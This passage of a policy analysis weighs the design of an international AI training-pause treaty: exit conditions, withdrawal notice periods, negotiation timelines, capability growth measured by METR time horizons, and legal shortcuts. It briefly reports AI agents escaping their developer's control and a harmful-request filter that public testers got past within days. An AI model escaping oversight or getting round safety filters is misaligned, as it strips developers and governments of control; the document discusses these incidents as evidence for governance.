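| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
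| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that parties set later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

A crude scoring system gives three points for a high grade, two for a medium and one for a low, and weights the four criteria 4, 3, 2 and 1. Progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, scores highest with 23 points out of 30. A period without incidents comes second with 21. That seems too high, because models under a limit may cause no harm only because the limit keeps them weak, and someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an incident on purpose.

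Preparedness is the right thing to measure, but someone has to define it. A council of experts could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the treaty. Governments might not accept the council's estimate, because some care more about unemployment or are less cautious.

Another option is a list of technical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, that researchers must solve before training resumes. One problem might be to prove mathematically that a system can't produce certain harmful outputs. Researchers could finish such a list sooner than expected. AI solved one of the Millennium problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, as Landymore (2026) mentions in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Finishing early would be good news only if the list captured what makes AI dangerous. If governments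 had merely chosen problems that were easy to state, training could resume while the dangers remained.

Practical tests have the opposite weakness. Finke cites a system for blocking harmful requests that no tester got past on all ten test questions in 3,000 hours of paid attacks. When its developers opened it to the public, several people did so within five days. A condition based on the paid trial alone would have lifted the limit too early.

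### Five years, then a decision

Finke would leave the conditions for later because nobody can write good ones yet. The agreement would run for five years, with the training limit in force throughout. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions, which must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire.

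This is more realistic than asking negotiators to settle the science before they sign. It also gives the organisation several years of evidence about how safety research fares under a limit. But with a fixed date, companies know when to have their chips and plans ready. Five years is also longer than the response window allows in most of Gan's examples.

The bigger difficulty is that extending the agreement takes the parties' consent, so a government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. MIRI's draft has the opposite problem, since either council member could keep the pause going. Miotti's treaty would have let an agency lift the ban if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build superintelligence safely. This avoids both vetoes, but no great power is likely to let one organisation make that decision.

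If a pause is meant to prevent an irreversible mistake, continuing it is the safer default. The United States and China might accept that default if the treaty also required a published review every year and gave each of them a right to withdraw. Finke mentions a partial remedy that would let a named group of signatories approve the conditions without the rest. This would prevent a small member from blocking the decision, but the United States and China would both insist on being in the group.

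### Four months' notice

Withdrawal clauses vary widely in how much warning they give:

| Agreement | Notice |
|---|---|
| New START; Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months |
| START; Miotti's treaty | 6 months |
| Nuclear prohibition treaty; MIRI's draft | 12 months |
| Paris Agreement | 12 months, after the first three years |
| Ozone treaties | 12 months, after the first four years |
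| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years |

Finke derives a four-month notice period from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members want to be free to train again before it catches up. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allowed 12 months, but developers had completed one frontier facility in about four, so members might have only four months. In a study of 86 international agreements, four months was at the 28th percentile of notice periods, which is short but not unusual.

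This reasoning is sound for a member that leaves because of an outsider and needs the notice period to be short. But the members that stay need enough time to respond, and a departing United States or China wouldn't have to build anything because it would already have the data centres.

A rough calculation shows how quickly such a country could move. Take one gigawatt site filled with H100s, allow 1,400 watts for each chip with its cooling and other equipment, and assume that the chips run at half speed:

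10^9 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 700,000 chips

700,000 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (3.5 × 10^20) ≈ 2,900 seconds, or 48 minutes

5 × 10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^20) ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 seconds, or 17 days

The country could therefore pass MIRI's limit within an hour of its notice expiring, and match the largest known training runs of late 2025 in under three weeks. It would first have to take the chips away from customers, and the model would need further training afterwards, but it would have four months to prepare for both. Companies also plan these runs well ahead. Landymore reports that Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November 2026 and moved the start to January. A company in that position could finish its preparations during the notice period, as Soviet weapons scientists did during the test moratorium.

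A departing country's rivals might lose further time because of the notice rule. If China gave notice on 1 March and the United States took six weeks to decide to follow, American companies would have to wait six weeks longer than Chinese ones to resume training. The Washington Naval Treaty avoided this because one country's notice ended the treaty for everyone. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and all the parties were free to build at the end of 1936. A pause treaty could likewise let every member resume when the first one leaves, which would also make leaving less attractive because it would bring no head start.

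The treaty should also require a state that suspends or cancels its withdrawal notice to restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave. In 1993, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended that notice one day before it took effect. In 2003 it announced that it needed only one more day to leave.

If the notice period is longer, a government that feels trapped may cheat instead of leaving openly. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, but Washington and Beijing would probably not accept that. They could instead agree on a normal notice period of 12 months and cut it to four when inspectors or satellite images confirm that a non-member is building a large enough data centre. During either period, inspectors would stay at the departing country's sites and its developers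 would remain bound by the limit.

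## How quickly a treaty could be made, and what speed costs

The triggers, exit conditions and notice periods of a pause treaty matter only once it is in force. In one case, governments went from drafting a text to a binding treaty in just over three months. In another, there is still no binding treaty after more than thirty years. In the table, preparation runs from the first official proposal, campaign or technical work to the start of formal talks, so those figures depend partly on judgement.

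| Agreement | Preparation | Formal talks | Signature to entry into force | States in the talks | Verification | US, Russia (or USSR) and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | 3 years | Nearly 5 years on and off, then 10 days | 2 months | 3 in the final round | Each party's own instruments | US and USSR joined |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Nearly 6 years | 30 months | 4 months | 2 | Each party's satellites and other instruments | US and USSR joined |
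| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | 2 years | 4 weeks | 1 month | 62 | None | All joined |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Nearly 2 years | 9 months | 15 months | About 60 | Governments' own reports | All joined |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | 18 years | 32 months | Not in force after 30 years | 61 | Worldwide sensors, with inspections once in force | All signed, none is a ratifier today |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | 4 years | 14 months | 15 months | About 90 | Mostly governments' own reports | None joined |
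| Nuclear prohibition treaty, 2017 | Nearly 4 years | Under 7 months | 40 months | About 125 | Existing nuclear inspections | None joined |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | 2–3 years | 2 years | Not in force after 2 years | 57 and the EU | Governments' own reports | US signed |

The number of governments negotiating explains little of how long a treaty takes. Experts from 62 states drafted the nuclear accident convention in four weeks, while two governments needed 30 months for the SALT I agreement. How much the agreement required of them mattered more. None of the eight agreements combined quick negotiation, strong inspections and obligations on the most powerful states, and a pause treaty would need all three.

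### Five months after Chernobyl

The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government took nearly three days to tell neighbouring countries. On 21 May the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to call in experts to draft a convention on early warning. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that the experts worked in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on the text by consensus. The agency's members adopted it on 26 September. The United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed it the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

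The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) built on guidelines for reporting accidents that the agency had published in 1984 and the Soviet Union had helped to write. The convention was also very easy to bring into force. Under Article 12, a state could bind itself by signature alone, and three such states were enough.

To finish that quickly, governments settled for a modest treaty. A government must report an accident only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another country's safety. The conference rejected attempts to include nuclear weapons accidents and smaller releases. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today". It isn't clear that the convention would have helped in April, because the head of the Soviet delegation blamed the delay on a failure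 to understand how bad the accident was.

The OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties. A similar treaty for AI would make reporting through the US–China incident channel a legal duty and open the channel to other states. Governments could probably write one in a few months, but it would not stop any AI training.

### A five-year freeze on missiles

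The SALT I interim agreement froze some offensive weapons, but it took years to reach. The United States had proposed a freeze on nuclear missiles in January 1964, after broader plans for general disarmament had failed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia then delayed the talks, which began in November 1969. The negotiators failed to reach a comprehensive agreement, and in May 1971 they settled for a permanent treaty on missile defences and a temporary interim agreement on some offensive weapons.

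President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Interim Agreement on offensive arms on 26 May 1972. Under the Interim Agreement, neither country would start building new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles for five years. The United States had 1,054 of these launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,618, including those under construction. Each country could count the other's launchers by satellite, so the agreement needed no inspectors.

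Washington could accept the smaller number partly because it had more warheads and bombers, and partly because the freeze was temporary. An expiry date could help with China in the same way. Beijing would refuse to stay behind forever but might agree to a freeze of a year or 18 months while the two sides negotiated something fairer. That freeze would also end at about the time when, in Gan's main example, cheating becomes too expensive to deter.

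However, the freeze limited launchers but not the number of warheads each missile carried, and the United States was already fitting several to a missile. Both arsenals grew by thousands of warheads during the 1970s. A pause that limited only FLOP would similarly leave developers free to improve their algorithms. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, concludes that the interim agreement was not significant as arms control.

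Its replacement was also late. In the text that the National Academies reprint, both countries promised to continue active negotiations, but they did not sign SALT II until June 1979, nearly two years after the freeze expired, and the US Senate never approved it. When the freeze expired, each side said it would keep to the old limits.

### How far AI moves during the talks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress with a "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Over *t* months it therefore grows by a factor of

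2^(t ÷ 3.6)

| Talks as long as those for | Months | Growth in task length | If the doubling time is 10% longer or shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident convention, counted from the accident | 5 | 2.6× | 2.4–2.9× |
| Montreal Protocol | 9 | 6× | 5–7× |
| Landmine ban | 14 | 15× | 12–20× |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 24 | 100× | 67–170× |
| SALT I interim agreement | 30 | 320× | 190–610× |

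The best public models can do tasks in METR's new set that would take a person about 27 hours. If the trend held, models could do 400-hour tasks, or ten weeks of a person's work, after 14 months of talks. After 24 months, they could do tasks of about 2,700 hours, well over a year's work.

Most of these tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can usually check the answer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the human completion times are for people new to a project, such as freelancers, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day. Models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable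 Tasks* (2026).

A task that takes a hundred times longer is also not a hundred times harder. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of how long they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times in several ways. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

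Ramez Naam, one of Plan A's critics, thinks the charts are badly misleading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a projection from METR's data, 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, with about 12 minutes from OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' work. A lower figure alone wouldn't help negotiators, because AI capabilities would still grow by the same proportion while they talked. More importantly, Naam claims that OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October. If that continues, governments have more time than the table suggests, but four months of data from one company is weak evidence.

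No one knows how long a time horizon would make a model dangerous. But much of METR's testing covers the kind of work involved in building AI, so its trend is a fair guide to how quickly a draft treaty's assumptions will become outdated.

Some forecasters expect the decisive change in AI, the ability to replace a company's whole human research staff, before most treaties could be ready. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think AI will probably reach this point sometime in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Talks that began in January 2027 and moved as fast as those on landmines would end in March 2028. In August, though, the most bullish of these forecasters had given only a 50% chance of AI having that ability before 2029. The forecast is a reason to negotiate quickly, but it has changed too much in three months to be a good basis for a timetable.

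### Legal shortcuts

The simplest way to save time is to let countries bind themselves by signature alone, as the nuclear accident convention did. Trump and Xi could then bind their countries on the day they met. But the United States didn't use this option in 1986, even for a treaty about reporting accidents, and ratified the convention on 19 September 1988, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1988). A signature also doesn't give a government new power over its companies. For a pause, Washington would need a law already in place, or would have to stretch existing powers like those it used against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

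Another route is provisional application under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets states carry out a treaty before it enters into force if the text says so or the negotiators agree. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) explains how this works, and its commentary stresses that provisional application is voluntary and that domestic law may limit it. It can last a long time. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the mid-1990s. The weakness is that, by default, a state can stop as soon as it tells the others that it doesn't intend to join. A pause treaty would have to apply its normal withdrawal notice period to provisional application too, or the pause could end abruptly.

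The SALT negotiators used a milder version. The Department of State (1972) told Nixon that, until the two agreements took effect, both sides would avoid doing anything the agreements prohibited, unless one gave notice that it would not go ahead.

In the United States, an executive agreement avoids the two-thirds vote in the Senate. The SALT interim agreement, which froze missile forces, was an executive agreement. Because it was limited in scope and time, the State Department recommended approving it by joint resolution, which takes ordinary majorities in both houses. This made approval easier but not faster. The Senate approved the treaty on missile defences in early August 1972, but approval of the interim agreement took until late September, and it entered into force on 3 October (*Interim Agreement*, 1972). Senators also used the resolution to demand that a later treaty not leave the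 United States with smaller forces than the Soviet Union. *Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement* (Nixon, 1972) says that Nixon had wanted Congress to reach its own conclusion. A pause would be safer from the next president if Congress had done so. Today a minority can filibuster a joint resolution, so it would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, compared with 67 for a treaty.

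A president could make an agreement without Congress in a day, but the next president could leave it almost as easily. Chinese negotiators would remember that Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change without a Senate vote and that Trump withdrew from it.

China's procedure can be quick. The State Council can approve less important agreements, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which ratifies important ones, normally meets every two months. It approved the Paris Agreement less than five months after China signed. The committee follows the Communist Party leadership, so its vote adds little delay. For the same reason, the vote gives little assurance that China will keep its word if the leadership changes its mind. China has still not ratified the comprehensive test ban it signed in 1996, probably because the United States hasn't either. How soon both countries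 ratified a pause would therefore depend on the US Congress.

The fastest method is for each government to announce its own moratorium. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush said that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar measures eight days later. These measures removed thousands of weapons without a treaty, but they included no means of verification, and American officials later accused Russia of not fully carrying out its pledges.

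For AI, parallel moratoria would be most useful during the talks. Without them, developers who saw a ban coming would start the largest training runs they could, much as the nuclear powers rushed to carry out tests in 1958. The moratoria would be fragile, because either government could end its own with an announcement. They might also make the talks less urgent, as the nuclear testing moratorium seems to have done.

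Negotiators can save time later by putting a treaty's numbers and definitions in an annex that the parties can change without ratifying again, as with the ozone adjustments. Amendments to the nuclear accident convention bind only the states that consent to them. How much time an annex saves depends on the procedure for changing it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a short procedure for changing its lists of chemicals, but one objection sends a proposal to a full conference. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, additions to the list covering that family of poisons did not take effect until June 2020. The drawback of a quicker procedure is that legislators would approve a treaty without knowing how strict it might become.

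### When a quick treaty is worth signing

How much thoroughness to give up depends mainly on the danger of waiting. Suppose a quick treaty would hold with probability *p*, and a thorough one with a higher probability *q* but *d* months later. Let *h* be the monthly risk, while there is no treaty, of something irreversible. If governments had to pick one, the quick treaty would be better when

h × d > ln(q ÷ p)

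Suppose a quick treaty would take five months and have a 40% chance of holding, while a thorough one would take 24 months and have a 70% chance. The quick treaty is better only if the risk from waiting is above about 3% a month, or 30% a year. Most governments would put the risk far lower, so on these numbers they should wait for the thorough treaty.

Governments could sign a quick agreement first and replace it later with a thorough treaty. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that the risk of disaster is 2% a month. Waiting 19 months for the thorough treaty would then mean a 32% chance of disaster in the meantime. An interim agreement with a 40% chance of holding would cut that to 19%. Signing it would be worthwhile unless it lowered the thorough treaty's chance of holding from 70% to below 59%. The main disagreement is over how an interim agreement would affect that chance. It could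 raise it by building habits of cooperation, or lower it by removing the pressure for anything better.

Whether the quick agreement holds depends on which parts the negotiators leave for later. New institutions can wait, because American and Chinese officials can do the first inspections themselves. The SALT agreements relied on satellites that the United States and the Soviet Union already had, and the two countries set up a joint commission for complaints afterwards. Other countries can join later, since the United States and China have most of the computing power. The conditions for ending the pause can also wait if the agreement has an expiry date, so that neither side has to accept an indefinite ban.

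The training limit can't be left for later, because both governments need to know which training runs are illegal, how to count the FLOP, and whether further training of an old model counts. They also need enough verification to satisfy each other, though not the rest of the world. For an agreement of about a year, declarations of data centres, site visits and satellite images might be enough, because a short pause gives a cheater less time to benefit from new chips and algorithms.

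The original treaty should also include a way to amend the limit, because negotiators who had to reopen the whole treaty each time algorithms improved would always be behind. They should set the initial limit just before signature, since a number chosen at the start of two-year talks would be badly out of date by the end.

### The case for taking longer

The missile freeze offers an argument for taking more time. It banned the conversion of launchers for light missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but the two sides never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The United States issued its own definition, which the Soviet Union did not accept. The Soviet Union then put the SS-19, a much larger missile, into silos built for light ones. This broke no agreed rule, but American critics treated it as cheating, and their suspicion made it harder to win support for SALT II. A hurried pause treaty that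 left "training run" undefined would invite a similar dispute the first time a company split one large run into two.

A pause that collapsed could also leave the world worse off than before, since companies might restart with more chips and better ideas. A government that had complied would have fallen behind and would be unlikely to trust a second agreement.

The test bans suggest this loss of trust needn't be permanent. The Soviet Union broke the testing moratorium in September 1961 and signed the partial test ban 23 months later. But the Cuban missile crisis came in between, and nobody should count on a near-disaster to restore trust after a treaty fails.

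More time would also allow better inspections. A treaty that had tamper-resistant monitors on chips could safely last longer than one that relied on visits. But a thorough approach can also fail. Mistaken earthquake figures delayed the first test-ban talks, and inspections under the comprehensive test ban can't begin because that treaty still hasn't entered into force. It is more useful to work on what the first parties need in order to trust each other than to use the time winning over everyone else.

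### Drafting before the crisis

Five months after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped, the United States and China had a dialogue and an agreement to set up an incident channel. Governments signed a binding convention within five months of the Chernobyl accident. They went further after Chernobyl partly because it killed 31 people within months and spread fallout across Europe, while the agents' break-in did much less harm. Diplomats in 1986 also had an agency to meet in and two-year-old guidelines to turn into law, whereas in 2026 they had no agreed text on AI incidents or a pause.

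Blix remarked in 1986 that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation." A crisis can quickly turn guidelines into obligations, but it adds little to what officials have already worked out. The proposals to cover weapons and smaller accidents went to the IAEA's board for later discussion. If the only AI text available after a disaster is about reporting incidents, governments will probably agree to a treaty on that alone.

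Much of the preparation can be done before anyone favours a pause. American and Chinese lawyers could agree on definitions. Norway or Canada could host practice inspections, which would also show how long it takes to confirm that a large run has stopped. Congress could pass a standby law that let the president halt training runs if China verifiably did the same, so that the slowest American step was finished before an emergency. The law would need safeguards, because a president could misuse a power to shut down companies. Legislators are more likely to write good safeguards when they aren't frightened.

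Preparation also has risks. Companies that saw a standby law coming might hurry to finish their largest runs first. Politicians might treat a finished draft as a substitute for a decision. A crisis clear enough to persuade both governments might also be too severe to recover from. Frightened leaders might adopt whatever complete draft was available, including its worst parts. MIRI's draft contains an article that permits air strikes on data centres, and it would be much safer for negotiators to argue about that article before a crisis than during one.
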